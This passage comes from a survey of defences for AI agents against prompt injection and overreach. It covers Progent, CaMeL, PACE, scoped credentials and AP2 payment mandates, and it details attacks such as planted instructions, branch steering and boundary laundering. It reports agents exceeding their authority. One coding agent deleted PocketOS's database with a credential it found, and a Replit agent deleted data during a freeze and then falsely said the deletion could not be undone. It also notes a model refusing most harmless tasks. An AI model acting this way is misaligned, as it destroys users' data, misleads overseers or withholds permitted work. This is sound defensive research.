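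The quality of the rules also depends on the model that writes them. Updates improved both security and task completion with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, updates improved task completion only slightly and substantially increased the number of successful attacks. These models may have copied false information into the rules or followed planted instructions. All of them are old by now, and newer models may write better rules, but a company that uses a small model to save money could still have this problem.

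Attackers can also target the updates directly. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding text to their attacks that asked the model to permit whatever the attack required. Averaged across four agents, the highest success rate was 4.0%, compared with 2.2% for ordinary attacks, an increase they describe as marginal. But this average understates the risk for the banking agent, which can move money. One version of the text raised that agent's rate from 2.8% to 12.5%.

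*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, that people make errors when writing them, and that updates may relax the rules when a tool returns hostile text. Progent includes tools for catching mistakes. One checks that a condition suits the type of its argument, and another warns when two rules for the same tool could apply to the same call, but neither can detect that A-7730 belongs to a thief.

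Requiring approval for each update that widens permissions addresses the danger from updates, but it relies on a person to spot the bad ones. In one setting, Shi and colleagues assumed a user with strong security awareness who would reject any attempt to add a malicious account. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved most of the planted commands they saw. Progent's prompts may be easier to answer well if they are rare and name the exact change, such as a new account on the list of suppliers, but the user still has to know or find out whose account it is.

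### Enforcing authority outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers cannot replace written rules by training the model to stay within its authority.

1. When a model writes something harmful, the harm is in the text. A model can learn to recognise such text and refuse to write it.
2. When an agent acts, the harm depends on whether the authority the action uses falls within the authority the user granted. In their notation, an action a is acceptable only if auth(a) ⊆ A, where A is the grant.
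3. Neither the grant nor the origin of the instruction appears in the text of the tool call. A command to delete account 7731 reads the same whether or not the user wanted it.
4. Training on such text therefore teaches a model to react to wording. A check on authority has to happen where the system holds a record of the grant, at the point where the tool call would run.

They cite a model that developers had trained to resist planted instructions. When retrieved text contained a request to delete a user's account, presented as part of a quality test, the trained model carried it out in 78% of such attacks, whereas the original model refused. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. They or their collaborators conducted all three studies behind their case, so independent replication would be valuable.

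The third step is too strong. A user who writes "pay only our known suppliers, up to $500" has put much of the authorization in the model's input, and the original model's refusal to delete the account shows that a model can sometimes judge authority from context. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that models don't reliably keep to their limits, even when they have read them.

There is good evidence for the weaker claim. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They ran four models on these tasks in a sandbox designed to leave the unauthorised actions possible. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning made almost no difference. Agents exceeded their authority more often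 under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Because the tasks were based on known failures, these rates are probably higher than those in everyday use.

Simple written rules could have stopped some of these actions. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. A policy that denied actions by default and allowed the agent only to read the forum would have blocked the post.

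Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, tested written rules against people trying to deceive an agent. The Open Agent Passport, his system for checking tool calls, gives each agent a signed list of permitted operations and limits, and denies a call if the checking service is unavailable. In a public contest with a $5,000 prize, participants tried to trick a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Of 788 attempts under a permissive policy, 74.6% succeeded, compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy. In several sessions, participants got the model to treat a transfer as legitimate and urgent, but the rules still blocked it. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding the time to reach the server.

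The contest shows that persuading a model doesn't change a rule outside it, but the comparison gives little evidence of how well such rules work in practice. Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as permitting no operations and setting a $0 limit, which would block every transfer, including legitimate ones. Elsewhere he says that it allowed transfers to approved recipients within limits. He doesn't report how many legitimate payments were completed under it. Participants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

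Li and Zhao also suggest that a check outside the model lets developers remove the model's own defences. The results from both systems suggest keeping them, since the model's judgement may be the only thing left to prevent a harmful call that the rules permit. Under the permissive policy in Uchibeke's contest, the model itself declined to try a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 7.2% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone and 0.9% succeeded with Progent.

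Such calls exist because rules over arguments can't fully express what a user meant. If the user says "pay the paper supplier's invoice", the rule permits a payment of $320 to A-1041 even if the invoice is fake, the company has already paid it, or the user cancelled the order last week. If the company keeps the right records, a rule can catch some of these cases, for example by requiring the invoice number to appear on a list of unpaid orders. "Pay it if the delivery was satisfactory" is much harder to turn into a rule. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within a task's legitimate permissions, and the first open problem Li and Zhao list is how to specify authority for open-ended tasks.

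Moving the check outside the model therefore still requires someone, often another model, to interpret the user's words. The move helps because a rule based only on the user's request can be written before whoever writes it has read anything from an attacker, and it is short enough for the user to inspect before any money moves. If the rule holds, a misunderstanding about an invoice can cost the company at most $500 per payment, and the money goes to a supplier it already knows and may be able to recover it from.

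## Permissions that follow the data: CaMeL

Unlike Progent, the Google DeepMind research system CaMeL tracks where every value in a task came from and checks that record before each tool call. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". These capabilities are tags that record where a piece of data came from and who may read it, unlike Hardy's capabilities.

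### Two models and an interpreter

Planted text can redirect an ordinary agent because the same model reads the text and chooses the next tool call. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing these jobs between two models, and CaMeL builds on his design. Willison (2025) describes how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. One model, here called the planner, receives the user's request but never the contents of emails, files or web pages. The other, the reader, handles that material but cannot call tools. A task then runs as follows.

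1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When a step requires someone to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the reader, which answers in a set format such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each new value with the sources of the values it came from.
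5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

No language model takes part in the last two steps. Willison considers this a major strength, because an attacker facing a detector that catches 99% of planted instructions will look for the 1% it misses. The design can also protect privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own machine could read her files, and the company that runs the planner would never receive their contents.

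### An address in altered notes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send budget.pdf to the address in my notes". The planner might write this program:

```
notes   = read_file("notes.txt")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=budget)
```

The table shows several things an outsider who can edit the notes could try. It compares the results when CaMeL only separates the two models with those when it also requires the user's approval for emails to anyone who isn't a known contact.

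| Change to the notes | Separation only | Separation and recipient policy |
|---|---|---|
| An added instruction to forward the user's other files | No effect, because the program has no such step | No effect |
| The outsider's address in place of the real one | The outsider receives the budget | CaMeL asks the user before sending |
| Another contact's address in place of the real one | The wrong contact receives the budget | The wrong contact receives the budget, unless another policy limits who may read it |

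Separation protects the list of steps and any argument that the user supplied, such as the name of the file. It doesn't protect the address, because the reader has to take that from the notes. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this gap in Willison's original design, using a request in which the notes named both the recipient and the document, so an outsider could choose both the document to steal and where to send it.

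The data policy closes the gap by using the tags. If the interpreter computes a value x from y₁, …, yₙ, then

sources(x) = sources(y₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(yₙ).

The address therefore carries the tag of the notes file, even though the reader extracted it and the notes never reach the email tool. Progent's rules could also require a known recipient, but they could not depend on whether the user typed the address or it came from a file.

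Tags do not show whether an address is correct. A new client's real address and an outsider's false one both come from the notes, so CaMeL would ask the user about either. Zhou and Zhang suggest using a trusted directory as evidence of who the recipient is, but not as authorization for further disclosures. This would reduce the number of questions, but only for people already in the directory.

### What CaMeL guarantees

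Planted text can't make a CaMeL agent take a step that isn't in its program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. With a data policy, CaMeL can also guarantee that certain values never reach certain calls.

The first guarantee assumes that everything the planner reads is trustworthy. A user breaks this assumption if she pastes an outsider's text into her request, as the Anthropic employee did in the exercise with the cloud credentials. A tool whose description contains planted instructions also breaks it, because the planner must read the tool descriptions to write the program.

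Even when the assumption holds, misleading text can do damage without changing the program. If the user asks for a summary of a report, whoever wrote the report can get the reader to produce a false summary. A program may also contain a choice that depends on the text, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, send the budget today". Control-flow integrity permits either branch because both were in the program.

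The interpreter's tags can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that Garby, Gordon and Sands found when a choice affects a value indirectly. Suppose a program sets the recipient to the user's accountant, then changes it to her manager if the notes mention a deadline. If they don't, the interpreter never runs the change, so the recipient keeps its trusted tag even though the notes determined who it was. Garby and colleagues also found a side channel, a way for information to leak without any tool sending it. CaMeL retries failed programs, and when a policy causes the failures, their pattern over several attempts can reveal something about the data the policy protects.

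Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that the data policies also burden users, who have to specify and maintain them and who tire of frequent approval requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that even he has trouble thinking such policies through. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks that Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines benign utility as the share of user tasks a model completes when nobody is attacking.

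The table's GPT-4o results come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which measured the undefended agent but took CaMeL's figures from its developers. The results for the other three models come from *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the agent with and without CaMeL and reported the attack success rate for whichever group of attacks succeeded most often.

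| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6% | 35.1% | 48.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7% | 60.0% | 99.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 100% | 36.1% |

CaMeL reduced task completion by 16 to 29 percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for. But when the GPT-4o agent was under attack, it completed more tasks with CaMeL (54.5%) than without a defense (50.0%), because successful attacks also disrupt the user's work.

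Either of two kinds of attack could explain the success rates of 28.1% and 36.1%, which seem to contradict CaMeL's guarantee. Li and colleagues consider systems in which planted text also reaches the model's planning, for example through tool descriptions, and such an attack would bypass the separation. Attacks that only change data would also succeed if no policy covered them. Both kinds of attack are realistic outside a benchmark.

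Other researchers have found larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when it was not under attack. Developers of a competing defence have less reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and CaMeL needs preparation. Its planner must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so someone must first describe the output's structure, which is missing from AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions.

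AgentDojo is also a weak test of security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried a much simpler defence, in which another model removes suspicious text from each tool's output before the agent reads it. With GPT-4o, this also reduced successful attacks to 0% and let the agent complete 74.1% of tasks, 20 percentage points more than CaMeL. They took this as evidence that the benchmark's attacks are too easy. A filter that recognises familiar attacks can therefore score as well as a design that rules out a whole class of attacks, and telling them apart would require stronger attacks.

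### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL fails legitimate tasks mainly because it writes its program before reading anything. Suppose the user's notes say, "Address has changed, see the contact sheet." An ordinary agent would open the contact sheet. CaMeL's program has no step for this, and the note can't add one because CaMeL prevents any data from adding steps, to keep outsiders from doing so. The reader therefore finds no address, and the task fails.

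Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks to this early commitment. They also observed a less visible problem when one agent delegated work to another. The second agent could not find data for the requested period or machine, so it returned data for a different one. The first agent's program didn't check for this and used the wrong data.

Some requests cannot be fully planned in advance. If a user writes "do what my manager's email asks", the steps are in the email, so a program written before the email is read cannot contain them all. On AgentDyn, another collection of agent tasks, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks with two of their models and 3.75% with the third, while undefended agents completed 63% to 75%. The scores do not separate the loss caused by planning in advance from the loss caused by adapting CaMeL to unfamiliar tasks.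 CaMeL's low attack success rates in the same test are not very informative, because an agent that completes almost no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit.

Researchers tried two responses in 2026. One writes more possibilities into the program, and the other lets the agent plan as it reads and checks provenance later.

### Planning for an unseen screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem hard to fit into CaMeL because they choose each action after looking at a new screenshot, and CaMeL's planner is not allowed to see the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that screens are predictable enough for the planner to plan for the possibilities, such as whether a website shows a cookie notice or whether a browser is already open.

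In the CaMeL-NOVA system, the planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it anticipates. At each branching point, the program has a vision model describe the screen, then has another model use the description to answer a yes-or-no question such as "is a cookie notice visible?" The answer selects the branch. The programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program never runs, because it covers situations that don't arise.

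Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications, and report that it retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Judging by the paper's totals, this figure is based on the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28%) with a single attempt. Achieving the higher rate in practice would require someone to tell which attempt will work. Running the attempts in turn on a real computer could also leave behind changes made by the failed ones.

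The CaMeL-NOVA paper reports that performance improved by up to 19% for smaller models. The small model UI-TARS scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA, but the second score was based on three attempts per task. Both scores also include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. On the other 339 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA solved 15.0% with one attempt, while the score for UI-TARS alone works out to roughly 18%. That loss of about three percentage points is small for a system whose planner never sees the screen.

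CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which plans one action at a time and hides tool outputs from the planner. It solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it called the planner again at every step.

These branches give an attacker more to choose from. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false information on the screen leads the agent into a branch that suits the attacker. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can send the agent to another website, because the program contains a step for closing such notices. A data policy is little help. A rule can check an email's recipient, but a click is only a position on the screen, and its effect depends on what is there. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying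 code and asking a second model to confirm each click. Attacks got past both defences, and settings strict enough to catch more of them also blocked harmless actions.

### Passing work between agents

Many systems use one agent to coordinate several specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL inside each agent does not protect the whole system. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to summarise data on job applicants and have the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, summarised it and included the summary in a message telling a notification agent to send it. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator and the database agent treated this text as data, and their programs stayed the same. But the notification agent's planner treated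 the coordinator's whole message, including the summary, as the user's request and added the email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. Claude Code's auto mode reviews a task before delegating it to a subagent for a similar reason. The researchers prove that if one agent can put a tool's output into its instructions to another, and some tool returns untrusted data, then some user request will let that data shape the second agent's plan.

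Multi-CaMeL sends each instruction separately from its data. For example, the coordinator would write "send the attached summary to the named recipient" and pass the summary as a variable that the notification agent's planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their tags when passed between agents, so data policies still work.

To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. "Separate" in the table means every agent ran ordinary CaMeL.

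| Model | Tasks completed: no CaMeL / separate / multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeding: no CaMeL / separate / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 1.5% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% | 2.1% / 0% / 0% |

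Every attack that got past separate CaMeL used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss in task completion as generally modest, but with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-CaMeL lost more than a third of the tasks that separate CaMeL could complete. They expect this loss to shrink as models improve, and the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 support this. Claude Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Excluding those refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% with separate CaMeL to 84.4% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than separate CaMeL's.

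The models that worked best with CaMeL also needed it least in this test, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public contest successfully attacked every leading model included. They also ran all their agents without data policies, and multi-CaMeL still stopped every attack. The attacks therefore evidently relied on adding steps, so the results provide little evidence of how well CaMeL would handle a changed address in the user's notes.

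### PACE

PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement) lets the agent read and plan step by step as usual, and checks each tool call just before it runs. Since no interpreter has tracked the data from the start, PACE reconstructs provenance from an audit record. It appends every proposed call and its outcome to this record and never changes earlier entries.

When the agent proposes to email the budget, PACE searches the values that earlier tools returned for the recipient's address. If it finds the address in the output of the file tool, it links the email to the notes. These links form a graph. The first of two checks looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that it can cut so that no path leads to the unsafe effect of the proposed call from either data that an outsider may have influenced or protected data such as passwords. It can cut only the new call's links, because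 earlier calls have already happened, and often its only option is to block the call.

The second check determines whether the user authorised the call's effects. PACE derives capabilities from the user's request alone, so planted text cannot widen them. It then compares them with the operation, its target and other details such as the remaining budget. This check is closer to Progent's rules than to provenance tracking.

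Reconstruction misses some of what CaMeL's interpreter would record. PACE can match an exact copy of a value and certain standard encodings of it, but not a paraphrase, a translation or text that the agent has split into pieces. CaMeL's tags stay attached in all these cases because the interpreter records which values it gave the reader.

On AgentDojo, PACE completed 59.7% of tasks with Qwen, 75.3% with DeepSeek and 72.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly as many as the undefended agents. The strongest attacks succeeded in 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of cases, respectively. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed almost no tasks, PACE completed 61% to 74%, and at most 0.06% of attacks succeeded. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Li and colleagues also ran a search that adapted its attacks to the defence. The search succeeded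 on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it, though with only 30 targets the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

These results come from a looser version of PACE than the one Li and colleagues prove guarantees for. In the version with guarantees, a call that the first check blocks stays blocked, but in the tested version the second check can restore it, which reopens the path from untrusted data to the unsafe effect.

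An experiment with parts of PACE switched off shows why they loosened it. On a sample of AgentDojo cases run with Qwen, each check alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 13.6% of tasks with the provenance check and 64.6% with the authority check, compared with 76.8% undefended. On the AgentDyn cases, the provenance check alone reduced completion to zero. Even the full system completed only 33.3% of those cases, half the undefended rate, so its losses, though small on the whole benchmark, may be larger for some mixes of tasks. The provenance check found a path to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded AgentDyn calls (88%). Most of what a useful agent does depends on something it has read, so a rule against outside influence on consequential calls will block much of its legitimate work unless something else establishes that the user wanted the call.

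## Credentials limited to one task: a deleted database and signed payment mandates

CaMeL and PACE check a tool call before it leaves the agent's system. The service that receives the call can also check it, but mostly has to rely on the credential sent with it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent used a credential that the company had created for a much smaller job.

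### How PocketOS lost its database

Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token for Railway's programming interface and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

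Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. Railway did not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so it could also delete volumes holding live data. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway asked for no confirmation. It also erased the recent backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of who they were. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

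The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises some caution because parts of the story come from the chatbot itself. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Crane's claims about the token and the missing confirmation do not depend on it. He mostly blames Cursor and Railway, but his own company had also left the token where the agent could read it and kept no recent backup elsewhere.

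### What a narrower token would have changed

If the token had permitted only changes to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. A token limited to staging might not have prevented the deletion, because it could have reached the volume if staging and the live system shared it. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether they did.

Giving the agent a narrow credential of its own would not have helped either, because it searched for another one. Every credential within the agent's reach has to be narrow, or a sandbox has to keep the agent away from the broad ones. Even a token limited to domains could have let the agent disconnect customers from the service, though that would have been far easier to reverse than the data loss.

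Crane also wants services to protect destructive operations with a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One example he gives is typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that as easily as a person. His other suggestions, such as a text message, work better as long as the agent has no access to the user's messages.

In a similar case in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* attribute the deletion partly to a freeze that existed only in words and a single credential that gave access to both the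 development and live systems. With separate credentials, Lemkin could have enforced the freeze by withdrawing the one for the live system.

### Tokens for a single task

A credential limited to what a job requires can still be too broad for a single task. Someone who manages domains needs to change them every week, but an agent asked to add one domain needs to make only that one change.

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one application to act on her account with another without sharing her password. An ordinary OAuth token carries scopes, the broad groups of operations that MiniScope chooses between. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes two extensions in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent gets a token that identifies both the agent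 making the request and the user it is acting for, so the service can apply stricter rules to the agent's requests than to the user's own. With Rich Authorization Requests, an application can ask for permission to perform one action on one resource, such as viewing a particular dashboard. With either extension, the user's organisation still has to decide what she may delegate, and the service has to enforce that decision.

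Agents also pass work to other agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review 89 sources and argue that authority should only shrink along the way from the user to the tool. If Aᵢ is the set of actions permitted to the i-th party in the chain, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ.

A service could enforce this by issuing a new token at every step. Another method is the macaroon, which Wu and colleagues mention among the precedents for their own design. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions to it, but nobody can remove them. The method uses a keyed hash H, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code and that nobody can practically reverse. The service has a secret key k and computes

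s₀ = H(k, identifier), sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the i-th condition. The token contains the identifier, the conditions and only the latest code. To add a condition, the holder uses that code as the key for the next one. To remove a condition, the holder would need the previous code, which cannot be worked out from the later one. When the token comes back, the service recomputes the whole chain from k and checks every condition.

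An agent with a macaroon for all of a company's domains could therefore give a subagent a version that works for one domain and expires in ten minutes. If planted text redirects the subagent, it can use the token only on that domain and only until it expires. But the first agent still has the wider token, so narrowing limits only the agents further down the chain.

Surapani and colleagues say that one of the main unsolved problems is how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions. For example, a token that gives access to one record at a time may let an agent copy an entire database.

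### One request for access

Vuppala became interested in the subject through a test of an assistant built to file access requests. A tester told it that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing a request. If such an assistant works through a shared administrator account, it is a confused deputy, and the log records only that an administrator granted the access.

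Vuppala describes a safer design using a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks for permission to view a dashboard about a customer called Acme.

1. The system identifies Emily from her signed-in session and finds the dashboard in a catalogue of those she may know about. If two match, the agent asks her which one she means.
2. A policy check establishes that she works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
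3. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
4. The request system compares the agent's submission with this record, accepts it once and returns a tracking number. If the agent never uses the authority, it expires.
5. If the reply gets lost and the agent submits the same request again, it receives the original tracking number, and the system creates no second request.
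6. After the designated approver agrees, a separate service reads the details from the record, checks that Emily is still eligible and asks the application to grant access. The agent never has the credential for this step.

If Emily now writes, "Can you just give me access?", the agent may try, but the application blocks the attempt because the agent's connection can only check permissions. Emily's confirmation is valid only for submitting a request. It also has to come from her, because the record is worthless if the agent can press its own approval button. Vuppala therefore recommends a fingerprint or a similar check for risky requests.

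The UT Austin slides show how to build such an approval. The record includes a hash of the exact action, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that the system accepts only once. Changing the recipient or the amount changes the hash, which invalidates the approval.

A single-use approval can be used twice if two requests arrive together and the system checks both before marking the approval as used. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues had their system check and mark the approval in one indivisible step. In each of 100 tests, they sent 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, and exactly one succeeded. Their program was a small demonstration that kept its records in memory, and a service spread over many servers would have more difficulty guaranteeing this result.

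Following this procedure for every tool call would be exhausting. The slides reserve approval of the exact action for operations such as sending email, publishing grades or deploying software, and call for a second person or a break-glass procedure before an agent deletes data. Reading and reversible local edits need no approval. Vuppala doesn't report how much his design slows people down.

### Signed mandates for a purchase

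Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping, where the user, the shop and the payment companies may have no reason to trust one another's software. Google published the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, will standardise it further. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and states that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers."

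AP2 grants authority through mandates, which are digitally signed records. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves a mandate on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. Each purchase needs two mandates. Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which covers one exact purchase.

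| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Authorises the purchase of particular items | Authorises the payment for them |
| Closed form contains | The checkout signed by the merchant, and a hash of it | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment method |
| Open form can limit | Merchants, items and quantities | Payees, amounts, payment methods, dates, repeat payments and total budget |
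| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and, where involved, the card network |
| Who signs if the buyer is present | The user, or the agent's provider after she approves | The same |
| Who signs if the buyer is absent | The user or provider signs the open form, and the agent signs the closed one | The same |

Suppose a user at her screen wants to buy a pair of shoes for $199. The agent fills the basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the price. The trusted surface shows her the purchase, and she approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase. The merchant checks that the hash in the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout. A thief who steals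 the Payment Mandate can't use it to buy a laptop, because the laptop's checkout has a different hash. The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt.

### When the buyer is absent

If the user wants the agent to buy the shoes later, she approves open mandates before she leaves. In an example from AP2's documentation, the open mandates allow the agent to buy one pair of a particular limited-edition shoe, from one merchant, for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds the shoes for $199, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the limits on items, and the credential provider checks the limits on payment and would refuse a payment of $205.

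AP2 can also limit the total of a series of purchases, which Progent's example rule did not. With an AP2 budget of B, a new payment a passes only if

a + (a₁ + … + aₙ) ≤ B,

where a₁ to aₙ are the earlier payments under the same open mandate. The checker has to keep a running total, so the limit works only if somebody stores that total reliably.

Following default deny, a checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as unmet, and it can ask the user to come back and approve the exact purchase. But it can only enforce limits that someone has written, so how much damage a redirected agent can do depends on the limits each company sets. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that AP2's sample agent for absent buyers sets allowed payees and a range of amounts, while the sample for buyers who are present leaves the limits empty.

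The rules on repeated use are also weaker than in Emily's case, where the system receiving the request enforces single use. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) criticised the earlier version of AP2 for not requiring those who check mandates to enforce single use. Version 0.2 instructs the shopping agent not to present another purchase under the same open mandate until it receives a signed rejection of the first. It also suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The main protection against buying a second pair of shoes is therefore in the software around the agent, which the payment companies don't control.

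### What a signature leaves open

A valid set of mandates proves which key signed which terms, that the terms have not changed since, and that the payment belongs to that purchase. The key may not be the user's, because AP2 also lets merchants and payment companies trust the agent's provider to sign after obtaining the user's approval. The signature then shows only that the provider vouches that the user approved.

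A signature cannot show that the user understood what she approved. The agent writes the terms, and the user approves them on the trusted surface, which is another approval prompt. This prompt should work better than a coding agent's, since it appears once per purchase and shows a price and a product instead of a shell command. But some buyers will presumably approve purchases as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved commands.

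A signature also can't show that the purchase serves the buyer. If false claims in a product listing lead the agent to choose the $199 shoes over a better pair at $120, the merchant, price and hash still pass every check. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2 and report that planted text changed its ranking of products in every attempt. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may resist better, but AP2's signatures would not correct the ranking for any model. According to AP2's documentation, the agent may choose badly, and the limits only bound the loss. The specification's statement that limits let a checker verify a match with "the User's intent" is too strong, because the checker can verify only a match with the terms she approved.

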